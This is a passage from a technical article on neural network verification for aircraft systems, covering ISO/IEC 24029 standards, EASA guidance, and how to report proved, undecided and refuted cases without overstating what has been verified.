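This system may not need a network at all. Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026), in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, compress the tables without changing any advisory and report a significant reduction in memory and fast, predictable execution. In general, a guarded network is worthwhile only if the fallback is trustworthy but too large, slow or crude to use everywhere. Even a trusted table may contain bad advisories, which the hybrid is designed to repeat.

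### What official guidance asks for

ISO/IEC 24029-2, an international standard on formal methods for neural networks, lists three possible results of formal analysis: a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result (ISO, 2023). ISO warns that a guarantee around one test sample does not extend to other samples. Guarantees over all inputs are easier to define when each input has a clear meaning, as in aircraft collision avoidance, than when the inputs are individual pixels. The standard includes covering parts of the input domain among the tasks of verification and validation.

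ISO/IEC 24029-3, a companion standard on statistical methods, reached the draft stage in December 2025. The draft presents statistical testing as a way to complement formal methods, since testing can explore the domain more widely (ISO, 2025). Developers must cover as much of the domain as possible and compare each part with its own threshold. They may split the domain into regions, but must show that the split doesn't skew the result. An engineer could therefore report the proved and undecided parts separately, but would find it hard to justify leaving timeouts out of a success rate. The draft also requires any assessment of a move to new hardware to consider changes in arithmetic and in the order of operations, where applicable. Such changes caused several of the false proofs described earlier.

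The European aviation regulator EASA and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace examined formal methods in a report of April 2023, which EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA* summarises. They found that these methods can support several certification objectives, including those on stability and robustness, but that the tools need to scale better. Their test case was a network that estimates the remaining life of mechanical bearings for maintenance on the ground. A related study, *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment* (2023), replaces properties that should hold everywhere with a representative set. This makes verification practical, but if the set consists of small regions around samples, the warning in the ISO standard applies to everything between those regions.

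As Christensen and colleagues describe EASA's guidance, developers have to show that a network is stable and robust throughout the conditions it is designed for, including rare ones, and no finite set of tests can certify this. They argue that their hybrid meets the guidance's main objectives because it agrees with the table at every grid point. That is their reading of the guidance, not a decision by EASA, and their argument depends on a regulator accepting the grid as the whole domain.

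The aviation rules are also developing. AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) reports a first proposal in November 2025, with a second to follow in 2026. In 2026, EASA opened a consultation on a new version of its guidance that covers reinforcement learning and advanced automation. Jahn (2025) gives June 2026 as the target date for ED-324, the industry's planned standard for certifying machine learning in aircraft, but EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) still lists it as under development. A developer who wants to leave cases undecided should therefore agree with the regulator on what evidence is acceptable before starting the long computations.

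### Which claim the evidence supports

The table ranks four claims about a case or group of cases, from strongest to weakest.

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| No violation exists | A sound proof for the whole region that accounts for the deployed arithmetic, or a run on every possible input |
| Violations have at most a stated probability in use | Independent draws from the operational distribution, the undecided share *u*, the confidence level and the source of the distribution |
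| A named search of stated power found none | The tool, version, settings and time limit, with its sensitivity on false cases of similar difficulty |
| The case is unknown | The verifier's log, showing whether it ran out of time or memory or didn't support the network |

With a guard and a checked fallback, an engineer can make the first claim about the guarded system, but not about the network inside it. The order of the second and third claims is suitable for accidental failures, but where an attacker may choose the input, a strong search that finds no counterexample is the better evidence. The engineer can use a failed search to calculate the probability that the case is false only with a starting probability and a measured sensitivity for the search, as explained earlier.

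The wider of the two classifiers in the first section shows how easily the third claim turns into the first. α,β-CROWN proved 6,030 of its 10,000 cases and left 1,433 undecided. Suppose an engineer runs PGD on the undecided cases, refutes 33 of them and writes:

> The network is verified robust on 74.3 per cent of test images.

This adds the 1,400 remaining cases to the 6,030 proved ones. The narrower classifier has a proved share of 66.0 per cent, so a buyer who compares the two figures would choose the wider one, although its proved share is only 60.3 per cent. An accurate report would read:

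α,β-CROWN proved robustness on 60.3 per cent of test images. Another 14.0 per cent are undecided because α,β-CROWN did not prove robustness and PGD with 100 restarts of 100 steps found no counterexample. When the same PGD search was run on cases where the network was not robust but an earlier attack had missed the counterexample, it found one 6 per cent of the time.

The number of restarts and the sensitivity are invented for the example, but a reader needs figures like these to judge the search. With a sensitivity of 6 per cent, the failed search is almost no evidence about whether the 1,400 cases have counterexamples.
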